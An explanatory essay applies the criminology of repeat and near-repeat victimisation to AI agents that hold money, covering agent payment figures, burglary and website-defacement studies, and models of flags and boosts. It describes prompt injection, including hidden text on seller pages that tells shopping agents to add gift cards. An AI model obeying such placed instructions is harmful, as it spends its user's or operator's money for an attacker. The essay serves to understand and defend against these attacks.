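# Repeat targeting of AI agents that transact or hold resources

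## AI agents that spend money, and crimes that repeat

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by filling in a checkout form, issuing a refund or signing a cryptocurrency transfer. Agents began to handle real money in 2025 and 2026, and thieves now target them. Criminologists have found since the 1970s that crime repeatedly affects the same people, and that recent victims are at higher risk than others. Is the same true of AI agents?

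After an attacker tricks an agent into paying out $200, the next victim might be the same person, someone with a similar agent, or someone with no connection to the first. The next attacker might be the same one or a stranger. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and usually bears its losses, may have an hour to respond or a month. Almost nobody has measured any of this on agents in real use. Most of the evidence comes from burglary, fraud, attacks on other computer systems and one online game, so it matters which of these a claim rests on.

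### Three kinds of agent

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents that trade and pay, reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes its own transactions, deals with outside systems and needs no human approval for each payment. They grade autonomy from level 0, where the agent only gives advice, to level 3, where people set broad goals and the software does the rest. They think the new risks start at level 2, where the agent transacts freely within a policy and a person reviews the results periodically. The definition fits purchasing agents and crypto wallet agents well. It fits customer service agents less well because they hold no assets of their own, though an agent that can grant refunds without approval is still spending its operator's money.

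A purchasing agent buys things for a person. It controls a card number or digital wallet and the delivery details, and sometimes has wider access. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents active inside customers' accounts. The user gives the agent its instructions, but many other people can put text in front of it, because it reads product descriptions and reviews as it shops. Some purchasing agents check out through a protocol, in which the store gives the agent a structured checkout. Others use the store's ordinary pages as a shopper would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, found that the second method's share of agent orders rose from 15% in the week of 7 September 2026 to 80% in the week of 23 November.

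When a purchase goes wrong, the user usually bears the loss first. The user can dispute a card payment, and a cooperative seller can refund it, but how far the law helps is unsettled. In the United States, Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, caps the customer's loss at $50 if the customer reports an unauthorised payment within two days. It does not protect payments that the customer authorised. Backbase's *AI in banking* gives the example of someone who hands a friend their card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla instead, the bank owes the cardholder nothing. An agent with the user's card seems to be in a similar position to the friend. Major US banks seem to agree. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reported that they were telling customers they would be on their own if an agent got hacked or made a mistake.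 Regulators are now looking into such liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

A customer service agent talks to customers on a company's behalf. The bank agents in The AI Check In's *Leading Banks Hire Customer-Facing AI Agents* greet customers, offer guidance on products and may keep memory between sessions. Customer service agents are relevant to theft when they can also grant refunds, issue vouchers or change orders. Anyone can type to such an agent through the chat window, so an attacker needs no website or accomplice. The company bears the loss, and whether it can undo the payment depends on the payment's form. Staff can cancel an unspent voucher in seconds, but a refund that has reached someone's bank account is hard to get back, even if the company knows the customer's name.

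A crypto wallet agent holds the private keys to a wallet, or has delegated authority to sign with them, so it can move whatever the wallet contains. Mao and colleagues' survey uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building such agents, as its recurring example. Text can reach the agent from its owner, anyone who posts on a social network it follows, and any other agent it negotiates with. It can also come from anyone who names a token or writes a transaction memo, because the agent may read those too. The operator bears the loss, together with anyone else whose assets are in the wallet. Nobody can reverse the payment unless the recipient sends the money back. There is usually no chance to stop it either. In the on-chain payments that TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* describes, the agent signs the transaction and an intermediary broadcasts it, with no human review in between. The thefts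 involving the chatbot Grok and the trading agent Bankr were of this kind.

### How much agents spend

AI agents do not yet spend much money, at least in shops. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compared this with the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe had processed over the same period in 2025, which would put the agents' share at about 0.05%. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, gave an even lower figure of about one Black Friday order in 6,150. People seem more willing to take an agent's advice than to let it pay for them. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle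 transactions.

Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the Thanksgiving week as in the 2025 peak season, though the base must have been tiny. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. If Stripe's agent orders were of similar size, $20 million would be roughly 92,000 orders. The number of products is growing too. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported that Link, Stripe's digital wallet, served about 200 different agents by October. Agents are also used for more than shopping. Robinhood, a brokerage app, has launched both agentic trading and a credit card for agents, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

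Payments on blockchains, by contrast, are numerous and very small. x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request as it makes one, had carried about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions since May 2025, an average of 14 cents each, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a higher count by the trading firm Keyrock of over $73 million across 176 million blockchain transactions by agents between May 2025 and April 2026, or about 41 cents each. Visa's count is an adjusted figure for a single protocol, while Keyrock's covers agents' blockchain payments more generally.

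The amount a thief could take depends on the balance in the wallet and any spending limit, so neither average is much of a guide to it. An agent that pays 14 cents at a time may have access to thousands of dollars. Because so few agents are spending so little, there have been few crimes to count, and a short record with no repeats would prove very little.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, the attack peculiar to these systems, uses text to get a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It works because a language model reads everything as one stretch of text, including the operator's instructions, the user's request and any page the agent has just opened. Developers train models to give some of that text more authority than the rest, which usually works but is not guaranteed to.

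In a harmless example of prompt injection, a shop tells its customer service agent to answer only questions about kettles. A visitor then types into the chat that the agent should forget about kettles and write a limerick about otters. If the agent writes the limerick, the visitor has successfully injected a prompt.

Now suppose a shopper asks a purchasing agent to compare three kettles. One seller has added a line in pale grey type to its product description, telling AI assistants to end their answer with a limerick about otters. The shopper gets the comparison with a limerick underneath. This time the attacker, the seller, placed the text on a page and waited. The seller had no contact with the agent, does not know who the shopper is and may never find out that the trick worked.

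Security researchers usually use "direct injection" for text an attacker types to the agent and "indirect injection" for text placed where the agent will read it, but usage varies. Mao and colleagues classify malicious text in news articles and social media posts as "direct injection via data feeds", even though the attacker never addresses the agent. The terms "typed" and "placed" avoid this confusion.

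An attacker can steal money through an AI agent by typing an instruction to it directly or by placing the instruction on a web page it reads, but the two methods produce different patterns of victims. Someone who types to an agent reaches only that agent and normally sees its reply. An instruction on a page reaches every agent that opens the page until somebody removes it. One act by one attacker could therefore produce a dozen victims who have nothing in common except the page, and a record that listed only the losses would make it look like a dozen separate attacks.

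### Breach, deception and mistake

Agents also lose money in other ways, which are easy to confuse with breaches. A breach is an attack that makes the agent do what the attacker wants instead of what its operator or user asked for. It is still a breach even if no money is lost, such as when injected text leads an agent to attempt a $5,000 transfer and a $100 spending limit blocks it.

Ordinary deception gives an agent false information without changing its instructions. Suppose a scammer sets up a fake shop with invented reviews and offers a kettle at half price. The agent, asked by its user to buy the cheapest well-reviewed kettle, pays for one that never arrives. It followed its instructions correctly, and a human shopper might have done the same.

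One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the user would have wanted the payment if everything the seller wrote about the goods and the shop had been true. The user would have wanted to pay the fake shop if it had been real, but would still not have wanted the ten gift cards that a hidden line told the agent to add to the basket. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a page that falsely states that the user has already approved the purchase, which is a lie that also works as an instruction. It seems best to count this as a breach, because the lie is about what the user wants, and an agent should not rely on a seller's page for that.

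Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved, such as ordering ten kettles when the user wanted one. Mao and colleagues mention encoding and unit-conversion errors, which can cause an agent to send the wrong transaction even if it has reasoned correctly about the trade.

Predicting the next loss requires knowing whether the agent was hacked, deceived or mistaken, though the difference may not matter to the customer, and the banks that Collins describes treat hacked and mistaken agents alike. A mistake has no offender who might come back. If it happens again, the agent has a fault that the operator needs to fix. A crook with a fake shop may well return, and a filter for injected instructions would not stop a convincing lie about a product. An operator who logs all of these simply as "agent losses" will not be able to tell afterwards whether anyone attacked the agent twice.

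### Repeats and near repeats

The terms for repeated crimes come from criminology, where burglary is the standard example. Farrell and Pease (2017), in *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations*, describe how a burgled household runs a greater risk of another burglary quite soon, as do its neighbours. Repeat victimisation is a further crime against the same target, such as a second burglary at the same house. A near repeat is a further crime against a target that resembles the first in location or in kind, such as a burglary at a similar house nearby. Criminologists explain the pattern partly by lasting features that make a target attractive or vulnerable to any offender (the flag explanation) and partly by what the first crime taught or encouraged an offender to do (the boost explanation).

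AI agents have no street, so near repeats against them depend mostly on similarity "in kind". Farrell and Pease already count two thefts of the same type of phone as near repeats because the phones are alike. For an agent, the counterpart of a house is a deployment, meaning one running installation with its own model version, instructions, tools and spending limits. Two deployments on the same model with the same tools are neighbours in this sense, even if their owners live on different continents. Purchasing agents have many such neighbours. Three products, Meta's Muse, Grok and ChatGPT, placed 90% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last full week of November 2026.

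Repeat victims accounted for much of the crime in a 1998 study that Farrell and Pease cite. Sixteen percent of the population had suffered property crime, but 2% had suffered 44% of it. Personal crime was even more concentrated, with 8% of people having experienced any and 1% having experienced 59% of it.

Their figures for the United States show the same thing in a different way. In a year there were 37.4 assaults but only 8.5 victims for every 100 people. Each victim's first assault is not a repeat, so 28.9 of the 37.4, or 77%, were assaults on someone who had already been assaulted that year. If the same number of assaults had fallen on people at random, about 31 in every 100 people would have been victims, and roughly 17% of the assaults would have been repeats.

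If anything, these surveys undercount repeat crimes. They treat each year separately, so a crime in January is not counted as a repeat of one the previous December, and for a long time the British Home Office counted at most five crimes against any one victim. The evidence is a reason to look for the same pattern among AI agents, but it all concerns people and households, so it cannot be used to estimate how strong the pattern will be among agents.

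Looking for repeat targeting requires deciding who the victim is. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes Hayward and Maas's 2021 division of AI crime into crimes with AI, against AI and by AI. Theft through prompt injection is a crime against AI in this scheme, because it exploits a weakness in an AI system. But the agent has nothing to lose, so the victim is the operator or user who loses the money.

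This settles some cases that would otherwise be hard to count. A shop whose refund agent pays fraudsters in March and again in April is a repeat victim, even if the shop replaced the model in between. A user who loses money through one shopping app, switches to a rival and loses money again is also a repeat victim. If two strangers both use Muse and lose money to the same hidden line of text, they are two victims, and the second theft is a near repeat of the first.

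The rule is harder to apply on a blockchain, where the record shows which address lost the money but often not who owned that address. Registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but according to TRM Labs, declaring is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims, and most participants have not made one. An outside researcher therefore often cannot tell whether two robbed wallets belong to the same operator.

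## Why a victim is attacked again, and why similar targets follow

*Repeat Victimisation* (Pease, 1998), a review for the British Home Office, popularised the names "flag" and "boost" for the two explanations of repeat crime. Other criminologists call a flag "risk heterogeneity" and a boost "event dependence" or "state dependence".

Pease's example of a flag is a lovely house with no visible security on the edge of a poor area. Its appeal is obvious to any burglar who walks past, so it is burgled three times, perhaps by three people who have never met, without one burglary causing the next. In a boost, the first burglary leads to the second. The burglar may come back for things they couldn't carry, or the owner may leave the house easy to enter by patching the broken window with a cornflake packet.

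Pease compares this to a sports team that loses its first two matches. The coach needs new players if the team is bad, but should work on confidence if the first defeat destroyed it. Someone protecting a target after a crime has a similar choice. Fixing a lasting weakness is worthwhile at any time, because the danger is the same every week. But if an offender is likely to come back soon, protection that arrives a month late may be nearly useless.

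Both explanations can be true of the same victim. *Toward a Research Agenda* gives partner abuse as an example. Within one relationship, the abuser learns that there is no penalty and abuses the victim again, which is a boost. If several later partners also abuse the victim, some lasting vulnerability is probably involved too.

In *Like Taking Candy*, Farrell, Phillips and Pease (1995) argued that boosts often reflect a rational choice by the offender to attack the same victim again. A burglar on an unfamiliar street can only guess which houses are suitable. After one successful burglary, the burglar knows of one that is, and going back there takes the least effort. Whether returning is rational also depends on what the victim does next. Farrell and colleagues found that crimes tend to repeat where nobody in authority hears of the first one and the victim's response leaves the offender at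 little risk.

### Past victims look riskier even if nobody learns anything

A flag is easy to mistake for a boost. Suppose that, of 1,000 shops, 900 average 0.1 burglaries a year each and 100 average 1.0. These rates never change, and burglars learn nothing from their burglaries.

If burglaries strike at random at these rates, a shop that averages r burglaries a year has a probability of r × e^(−r) of having exactly one in a given year. That is 9.0% for a safe shop and 36.8% for a risky one, so about 81 safe shops and 37 risky shops will have exactly one burglary this year. Risky shops make up 31% of these 118, so the expected number of burglaries per shop in this group next year is 0.31 × 1.0 + 0.69 × 0.1, or 0.38, which is twice the overall average of 0.19.

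The same calculation gives 0.14 for shops with no burglaries this year and 0.84 for shops with two. An analyst who compared shops with one burglary to shops with none might conclude that a burglary causes another 0.24 burglaries the following year. The true effect is zero, and the difference arises only because shops that have been burgled are more likely to be the risky ones.

Mixed risk levels also make it look as if the effect of a first burglary wears off over time, even though every shop's risk is constant. Risky shops suffer 100 of the 190 burglaries expected in a year, so immediately after a randomly chosen burglary, there is a 53% chance that the victim is a risky shop, and its expected rate is 0.57 burglaries a year. If a year then passes without another burglary, the shop is more likely to be a safe one, and the expected rate drops to 0.38. After three years without another burglary,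 it is 0.16.

The decline in this example is slow, however. Of the shops burgled again within a year, only 12% would be burgled again in the first month, compared with about 8% if the repeats were spread evenly. Real repeats can come much sooner. *Analyzing Repeat Victimization* (Weisel, 2005), a guide for American police, reports that 60% of repeat commercial burglaries in Montgomery County, Maryland, came within a month and about 10% in the second month.

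Selection alone could produce such a steep fall if the risky group suffered crimes often enough. The apparent risk falls over roughly the average time between crimes at a risky target, which is a year in the example. For it to fall steeply within a month, some targets would have to suffer a crime every month or so even without any boost. That is implausible for most houses, but less so for something that anyone on the internet can attack.

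### Burglars who went back

Burglars often admit to returning to the same target. Pease reports that Ericsson interviewed 21 convicted multiple burglars and found that 76% had gone back to a number of houses and burgled them two to five times. In a larger study, Ashton and colleagues asked 186 people with burglary convictions in West Yorkshire whether they had ever repeated a crime against the same target, and 57 said they had done so with burglary.

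The burglars mostly went back because of what they had learned or expected to find. One said that knowing the layout made getting out much faster. Another returned after a few weeks, once the victim had replaced the stolen goods. Some had later found a buyer for things they saw on the first visit, and some had taken the keys. One man, though, burgled his father's business three nights in a row because of a grudge.

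Armed robbers gave similar answers in a study by Gill and Pease, although only 19% had returned to the same target. One who had robbed a factory and a shop twice said the victims "didn't learn."

Some of these answers fit a flag as well as a boost. A house that was easy to burgle may be easy for everyone, and another burglar might have picked it for the same reason. The boost comes only from the first visit, such as knowing where the cash is or having a key. Interviews also give little idea of how common each motive is. Clarke, Perkins and Smith point out in *Explaining Repeat Residential Burglaries* that prolific burglars may struggle to remember why they returned a particular time, and may agree to several reasons without being able to say how often each applied.

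Clarke and colleagues therefore compared what burglars stole in the first and second burglaries at 149 addresses in Dallas and 172 in San Diego. If burglars come back quickly for things they left behind, the second burglary should involve different items from the first. The researchers found no sign of this in repeats within 30 days. If burglars wait for victims to replace their property, later repeats should involve the same kinds of item. This happened more often than chance would predict, but the excess was only about 23% of repeat burglaries in Dallas and 10% in San Diego. The burglars may not have been the same both times, which weakens the test. Still, the stolen goods seem to explain only a small part of repeat burglary, so familiarity with the building, or flags, could explain more.

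A boost can also involve a different offender. Pease reports that almost half of the burglars Bennett interviewed had burgled a home after hearing about it from someone who had already done so, but the criminologist Kleemans notes that this sample contained just 10 offenders. In a later study by Hearnden and Magill, only 18 of 80 burglars had ever used tips or second-hand information to choose a home that had already been burgled. *Them Again?* (Bernasco, 2008) suggests that tips might be rare because a burglar who took the risk of the first break-in would like to keep the rewards, and because much of what the burglar learned is hard to explain to someone else. Neither reason would apply very well to a trick that consists of a few lines of text.

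### How often the same burglar is responsible

Pease estimated from the 1992 British Crime Survey that the same offenders commit about three quarters of repeat crimes. The survey asked people who had suffered several crimes of one type whether the incidents were very similar and probably the work of the same people. Averaged across types of crime, victims said yes for about 75% of repeats. But victims who were out when they were burgled are usually guessing. Early work by Steve Everson, a police inspector, gave a figure of about 80% for burglaries where the police had solved more than one crime against the same target. *Space–Time Patterns of Risk* (Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues, 2007) cites a much wider range from Everson's later work, from at least 37% to a possible 94%.

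Bernasco used police records from 1996 to 2004 of 3,624 burglaries in and around The Hague, each of which the police had connected to at least one offender. Bernasco compared every burglary with every other, about 6.6 million pairs, and checked whether each pair had an offender in common. The table gives the percentage of pairs that did.

| Time between burglaries | Same address | 1–100 m apart | 201–300 m apart | Over 1 km apart |
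|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 days | 98% | 89% | 63% | 2% |
| 8–15 days | 83% | 57% | 35% | 1% |
| 16–31 days | 93% | 48% | 20% | 1% |
| 32–62 days | 92% | 23% | 9% | 0% |
| 63–92 days | 70% | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| 93 days or more | 31% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

Across all intervals, 62% of pairs of burglaries at the same address shared an offender. That share dips in the second week and then recovers, which Bernasco thinks may be because burglars wait for their victims to replace what they took.

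The study's weakness is that the police had solved only 6.21% of the recorded burglaries. When they catch someone for one burglary, they ask about others, especially those nearby, so they are more likely to solve both burglaries in a pair if the same person committed them. Bernasco accepts that the percentages must be too high and puts more trust in their steady decline with time and distance.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the police solve 6% of burglaries, but solve half of a burglar's other crimes once they have caught that burglar for one. They would then solve both burglaries in 3% of pairs committed by the same burglar, but in only 0.36% of pairs committed by two unconnected burglars. Under these assumptions, the 98% for quick repeats at the same address would correspond to a true figure of 85%, and the 62% for all repeats to only 16%. The real bias may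 be even larger for burglaries close together in time, because the police are most likely to connect those. The same burglar probably commits most quick repeats, but the figure for slow repeats could be almost anything.

### One formula for flags, boosts and near repeats

A single formula can include all three effects. The risk to target i at time t, measured in crimes per year, is:

R(i, t) = b(i) + n × Σ s(i, vₖ) × g(t − tₖ)

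Here b(i) is the flag, the baseline rate of crime against target i. It differs between targets but does not change over time. The sum, Σ, runs over every past crime k, where vₖ is its target and tₖ is the time it happened.

The function g describes how the added risk fades. It is highest just after a crime, and the area under its curve is 1. The weight s(i, vₖ) is the share of the added risk from crime k that falls on target i. It is largest when i is the victim of crime k, smaller when i only resembles the victim, and zero when the two have nothing relevant in common. For each crime, the shares add up to 1 across all targets.

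The remaining symbol, n, is the follow-on rate. Because g and s each total 1, a crime directly triggers n further crimes on average, counting both those against the same victim (boosts) and those against similar targets (near repeats).

Suppose n is 0.3, with two thirds of the added risk falling on the victim and the rest spread evenly over 50 similar targets. The added risk fades exponentially, with an average delay of two weeks, and every target has a baseline of 0.19 crimes a year. Straight after a crime, the victim's risk rises by 0.2 crimes per two weeks, or 5.2 a year, an increase of 27 times the baseline. Eight weeks later the increase is about 0.1 a year. Each similar target's risk initially rises by 0.05 crimes a year, about a quarter of the baseline. Together the 50 targets can expect 0.1 extra crimes, half as many as the victim, but the change would be too small to detect in any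 one target's records.

The follow-on rate also determines the total number of crimes. One initial crime directly triggers n more on average. Each of those triggers n more, adding n² in the next round, then n³, and so on. If S is the total, including the initial crime, then

S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 + nS

Rearranging gives S = 1/(1 − n), if n is below 1. With n at 0.3, 100 initial crimes lead to about 143 crimes in total. The 43 follow-on crimes are 30% of that total, and in general the share of crimes that are follow-ons equals n.

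Reducing n can therefore prevent a lot of crime even if no initial attacks are stopped. When n is 0.5, 100 initial crimes lead to a total of 200, including the initial ones. Halving n to 0.25 cuts the total by a third, to 133. If n is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and crime grows until the police catch the offenders, owners fix the weakness or the targets run out.

The formula assumes that every crime has the same n, but the outcome of the first crime matters. Weisel notes that bank robberies are most likely to recur after a large haul. The formula also treats b(i) as fixed, so an analyst who fits the formula to real data will count any temporary rise in risk as a boost, whatever caused it.

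*A study of general reaction-advection-diffusion equations* (Yerlanov and Rodríguez, 2025) describes a more elaborate mathematical model that a team at the University of California, Los Angeles introduced in 2008. Each location's attractiveness rises from a baseline after a burglary, spreads to its neighbours and gradually falls back. Burglars wander but drift towards attractive places. Later researchers added police, who also drift towards attractive places.

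### Telling a flag from a boost

Differences between targets cause much of the confusion, and studying each target separately is one way to remove them. Suppose a house has exactly two burglaries in a year. If its risk was constant, the two dates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the year, so the chance that they are within two weeks of each other is 1 − (50/52)², or 7.5%. This chance is the same whether the house averages one burglary a decade or five a year. Among 1,000 houses with exactly two burglaries each, about 75 should have them within two weeks of each other. If 300 do, fixed differences between houses cannot be the reason for the excess.

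For one month, the same calculation gives 16%. Weisel cites studies in which 33% of repeat residential burglaries in Merseyside and 51% in Tallahassee occurred within a month. The comparison is rough, because real data include houses burgled more than twice, which have shorter gaps between burglaries.

Even then, the cause may be a temporary flag rather than a boost. Bernasco suggests that the residents may have gone on holiday, leaving the house visibly empty for a fortnight and attracting two unconnected burglars. Pease mentions an area that had a rash of burglaries every spring, when cutting the grass between the houses and the adjoining public land opened an easy route. Timing alone cannot distinguish such flags from boosts.

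The same offender coming back is some evidence that the first burglary made the second more likely, but it is not proof either. A burglar who lives opposite a tempting house may choose it twice for the same reasons that would have attracted a stranger. The interviews are more useful than the arrest records for judging whether the first burglary raised the risk of the second.

A similar method of attack also doesn't show by itself that the same burglar returned, because if a house has one weak door, every burglar will probably use it. But the door is just as weak six months later, so if it were the only reason for the similarity, slow repeats should resemble the first burglary as much as quick ones do. Ratcliffe and McCullagh, whose work Bernasco describes, found that quick repeats resembled the first burglary more closely in how and where the burglar got in. This is better evidence of a returning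 offender than similarity alone.

Johnson (2008), in *Repeat burglary victimisation*, tried to settle the question by simulation. The data covered 50,691 burglaries recorded over four years in Merseyside, a county with 590,856 homes, or about one burglary per home every 47 years. Johnson simulated burglaries in a population of the same size. In some versions, every home had the same risk, or the risk varied with fixed features such as a home's area, type or security. In others, a burglary also temporarily raised the risk of another at the same home.

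Fixed differences could produce concentrations of crime similar to the real ones, but they could not reproduce how quickly repeats followed. Johnson compared the models by adding up the squared differences between simulated and actual figures, so a lower score means a better fit. The best model without a boost, which let risk vary by area, scored 54,549. Adding differences in security features or types of home made the fit worse. The models with a boost all fit better, scoring between 6,725 and 29,223. The best of these combined a boost that faded over time with differences between areas.

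This is good evidence that fixed flags are not enough to explain burglary in Merseyside. It does not rule out temporary flags such as holidays, because the simulation held every home's underlying risk constant. *Exploring Theories of Victimization Using a Mathematical Model of Burglary* (2011) also reached this conclusion for near repeats. Differences in risk between homes could not reproduce the published patterns alone, but models that also included a boost gave a good qualitative match.

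Surveys of victims also point to a mixture of causes. Pease cites work by Lauritsen and Davis Quinet on young Americans, in which past victimization predicted future victimization partly because it changed something about the victim and partly because it revealed a lasting vulnerability. *Differential Vulnerability*, a more recent paper on the same question, says research generally finds that both contribute.

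The relative importance of boosts and flags is less certain. Pease believed that boosts were probably the main influence on repeat victimisation. But Weisel notes an American study by Lynch, Berbaum and Planty which found that the location of the home and the age and marital status of the head of the household, among other things, predicted repeat burglary better than an earlier burglary did. That finding seems to fit flags much better than boosts. The balance need not be the same for every type of crime.

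### Near repeats and the Knox test

Many burglaries on one street do not prove that crime spreads to the neighbours, because the street may simply be full of tempting houses. To separate the two explanations, criminologists have borrowed a method that Knox devised in 1964 to check whether childhood leukaemia behaved like an infectious disease.

In a Knox test, a researcher measures the distance and time between every pair of crimes, then counts how many pairs fall into each combination of distance and time, such as up to 100 metres and up to 14 days apart. To estimate how many pairs to expect by chance, Johnson and colleagues kept the locations fixed, shuffled the dates among them and counted the pairs again. They repeated the shuffle 999 times.

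After the shuffle, a street that attracts burglars all year still has as many burglaries, and so does a busy December. But the shuffle removes any tendency for burglaries in the same place to happen at the same time. If the real data contain more close pairs than nearly all of the shuffled versions, burglaries that are near each other also tend to happen close together in time.

In the Wirral, in north-west England, 366 pairs of burglaries occurred within 100 metres and 14 days of each other, not counting repeats at the same address. The 999 shuffled versions of the data had a median of 296 such pairs, and none had more than 366. If the dates and places of burglaries were unconnected, a count that high would occur about once in 1,000 attempts.

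The effect is detectable but small. The observed count of close pairs was 1.24 times the expected count, so about four fifths of them would have occurred anyway. The 70 extra pairs came from 2,545 burglaries, or roughly 0.03 per burglary. This is a very rough estimate of how much near repeats at this distance and delay add to the follow-on rate, because two follow-on burglaries from the same initial crime also form a pair with each other. Near repeats at greater distances and longer delays would add something as well.

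Johnson and colleagues ran the test on ten areas, two each in Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In all ten, houses within 200 metres of a burgled home had a higher risk of burglary for at least two weeks. In Canberra the effect reached 1,200 metres and lasted four weeks, while in Philadelphia it reached 200 metres and lasted eight weeks. The researchers had expected the effect to reach further where houses were more spread out. It did in three of the countries, but the American cities showed the opposite and the two Dutch areas did not differ.

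The pattern appears in very different places, but the test cannot identify its cause. Something temporary that affects a whole street, such as the newly cut grass, would produce the same result as a returning burglar. Bernasco's records make a returning burglar more likely. But the burglar had not necessarily left and come back. Earlier work by Bernasco found that a substantial share of near repeats happened on the same night or day as the first burglary, so those burglars were still on the same outing. Some of the danger to neighbours has therefore passed before anybody could warn them.

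Near repeats may also be a side effect of victims protecting themselves. Bernasco describes a burglar who comes back to a house, finds new locks and tries next door instead. This would help explain why Bowers and Johnson found that repeats were more common in poor areas and near repeats in wealthy ones, where people can afford to improve their security straight away. If so, repeats can fall without crime falling, and anyone measuring the effect of a repair needs to look at similar targets too.

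### Targets that are alike but far apart

Distance matters to a burglar partly because neighbouring houses tend to be alike. Johnson and colleagues cite research by Townsley and others that found more near repeats in areas where houses were nearly identical, apparently because a burglar who knew the layout of one knew the layout of many others.

This can work even when the targets are far apart. One burglar in the West Yorkshire interviews said that all the new petrol stations of a major chain had the same floor plan, so burgling one taught him how to burgle any of them. Pease calls near repeats between almost identical targets "virtual repeats". Another of his examples is the theft of two Ford Cosworths, a fast car popular at the time, from different owners. Weisel adds chains of shops with the same layout and the same habits, such as leaving a single clerk on duty or being careless with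 cash. Two deployments of the same AI agent would be another example.

The formula needs no new term for a virtual repeat, because the weight s then depends on the layout of the building or the model of the car instead of the distance in metres. A flag can also produce virtual repeats. If every petrol station in the chain has the same weak back door, different burglars may discover it independently, and the chain will suffer a series of burglaries without anyone having learned from an earlier one.

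There is much less evidence for virtual repeats than for near repeats on the same street. Pease relies on examples and one burglar's remark, and neither he nor Weisel reports how much the risk to one branch rises after a burglary at another. A researcher could test for virtual repeats with a Knox test that uses similarity instead of distance. For example, they could count the pairs of burglaries that hit the same chain within two weeks, then compare that count with the counts after shuffling the dates.

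It is hard to decide what counts as similar. The distance between two houses is a single measure, but two petrol stations may share an owner, a floor plan, a brand of safe or a night-shift rota, and only some of these matter to a burglar. As Pease says, any two crimes are alike in some ways and different in others. A researcher who tries twenty kinds of similarity will probably find one that seems to work, since about one in twenty irrelevant measures will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. The researcher therefore needs to choose the measure before looking at the crimes, preferably by asking what an offender would have learned from the first target that would help against the second.

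## Repeat attacks on websites, crypto protocols and fraud victims

A burglar has to travel to each house and will probably remember it, whereas someone who attacks websites can reach all of them equally easily and may use a program that treats every address alike. The evidence on whether past victims still run a higher risk comes from hacked computers, fraud victims and crypto thefts. None of it concerns AI agents, though these crimes are closer to attacks on agents than burglary is.

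Moitra and Konda's 2004 study of attacks on computer networks found a pattern much like that of burglary. According to Farrell and Pease's summary, 27% of the 6,684 sites suffered at least three attacks, and these sites averaged 12 attacks each. The ten worst-hit sites averaged 369. Repeats were most likely in the first week after an attack and tended to be the same type as the previous attack. They came fastest at addresses ending in .edu, which mostly belong to American universities, and slowest at those ending in .com.

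Farrell and Pease think the similarity between attacks may mean that the same offenders came back, but a lasting weakness could also explain it. The quick repeats are ambiguous too, because attackers hit some sites so often. Even if the data covered ten years, a site with 369 attacks would average one every ten days. At a constant risk, about half of its repeats would come within a week, even if nobody had learned anything from the earlier attacks. The ten worst-hit sites account for about a sixth of all attacks on sites with three or more. As with houses burgled twice, sites with exactly two attacks would be a better test.

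### Defaced websites

The largest study, *Repeat victimization by website defacement* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and colleagues, 2021), seems to contradict the burglary findings. Defacing a website means breaking in and changing what it displays, often as a boast. The study's data came from Zone-H, an online archive to which attackers submit their own defacements, and covered 9,117,268 defacements of 8,603,658 web domains between January 2010 and April 2017.

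Only 5.6% of the defacements were repeats, compared with 64% of robberies in the American figures that Farrell and Pease give. The number of repeats in a month was almost uncorrelated with the total number of defacements that month (r = 0.07), so repeats do not explain why some months had more defacements than others. The average time from a site's first defacement to its second was 690 days. Attackers returning to a site they had already defaced made up just 6.2% of repeats, and even those who gave revenge as their motive seldom came back.

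The burglary finding that a small group of offenders commits most repeats did apply to website defacement. Of the 66,648 attackers, 17,026 had defaced at least one site that already had a recorded defacement. The most active 1% of this group, about 170 attackers, committed 57.8% of all repeats.

Mass scanning could produce this combination. Suppose an attacker learns of a flaw in popular website software and writes a script that tries it on a long list of addresses, defacing every site where it works. The attacker may never read the names. Nearly all the victims are new because there are so many websites. A site becomes a repeat victim only if it is still vulnerable when another script, usually someone else's, reaches it. The attackers who run the biggest scans will commit most of the repeats without meaning to attack anyone twice.

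About 76% of the defacements were mass attacks. But scanning cannot fully explain why so few attackers committed so many repeats. Among repeats carried out one site at a time, the top 1% of attackers were responsible for 64%, compared with 46% among repeats in mass attacks.

The long average gap is largely a product of a Zone-H rule, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence that the burglary findings do not carry over to computers. Zone-H normally refuses a second defacement of the same site within a year, because listing a site advertises that it is vulnerable. A few got through anyway, but the study has almost no data on the first week or month, when burglars are most likely to return. A quarter of second defacements came within 403 days of the first, or about five weeks after the site became eligible again. Moneva and colleagues take this bunching as a sign that many more repeats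 happened during the first year but were not recorded. They may be right, but attackers who want credit also have a reason to wait until Zone-H will accept the site again.

The rule also makes the 6.2% hard to compare with burglary. In Bernasco's burglary records, 31% of pairs of burglaries at the same address more than three months apart shared an offender. The rough correction used earlier would cut that to about 5%, so attackers may return to websites after a long gap about as often as burglars return to houses.

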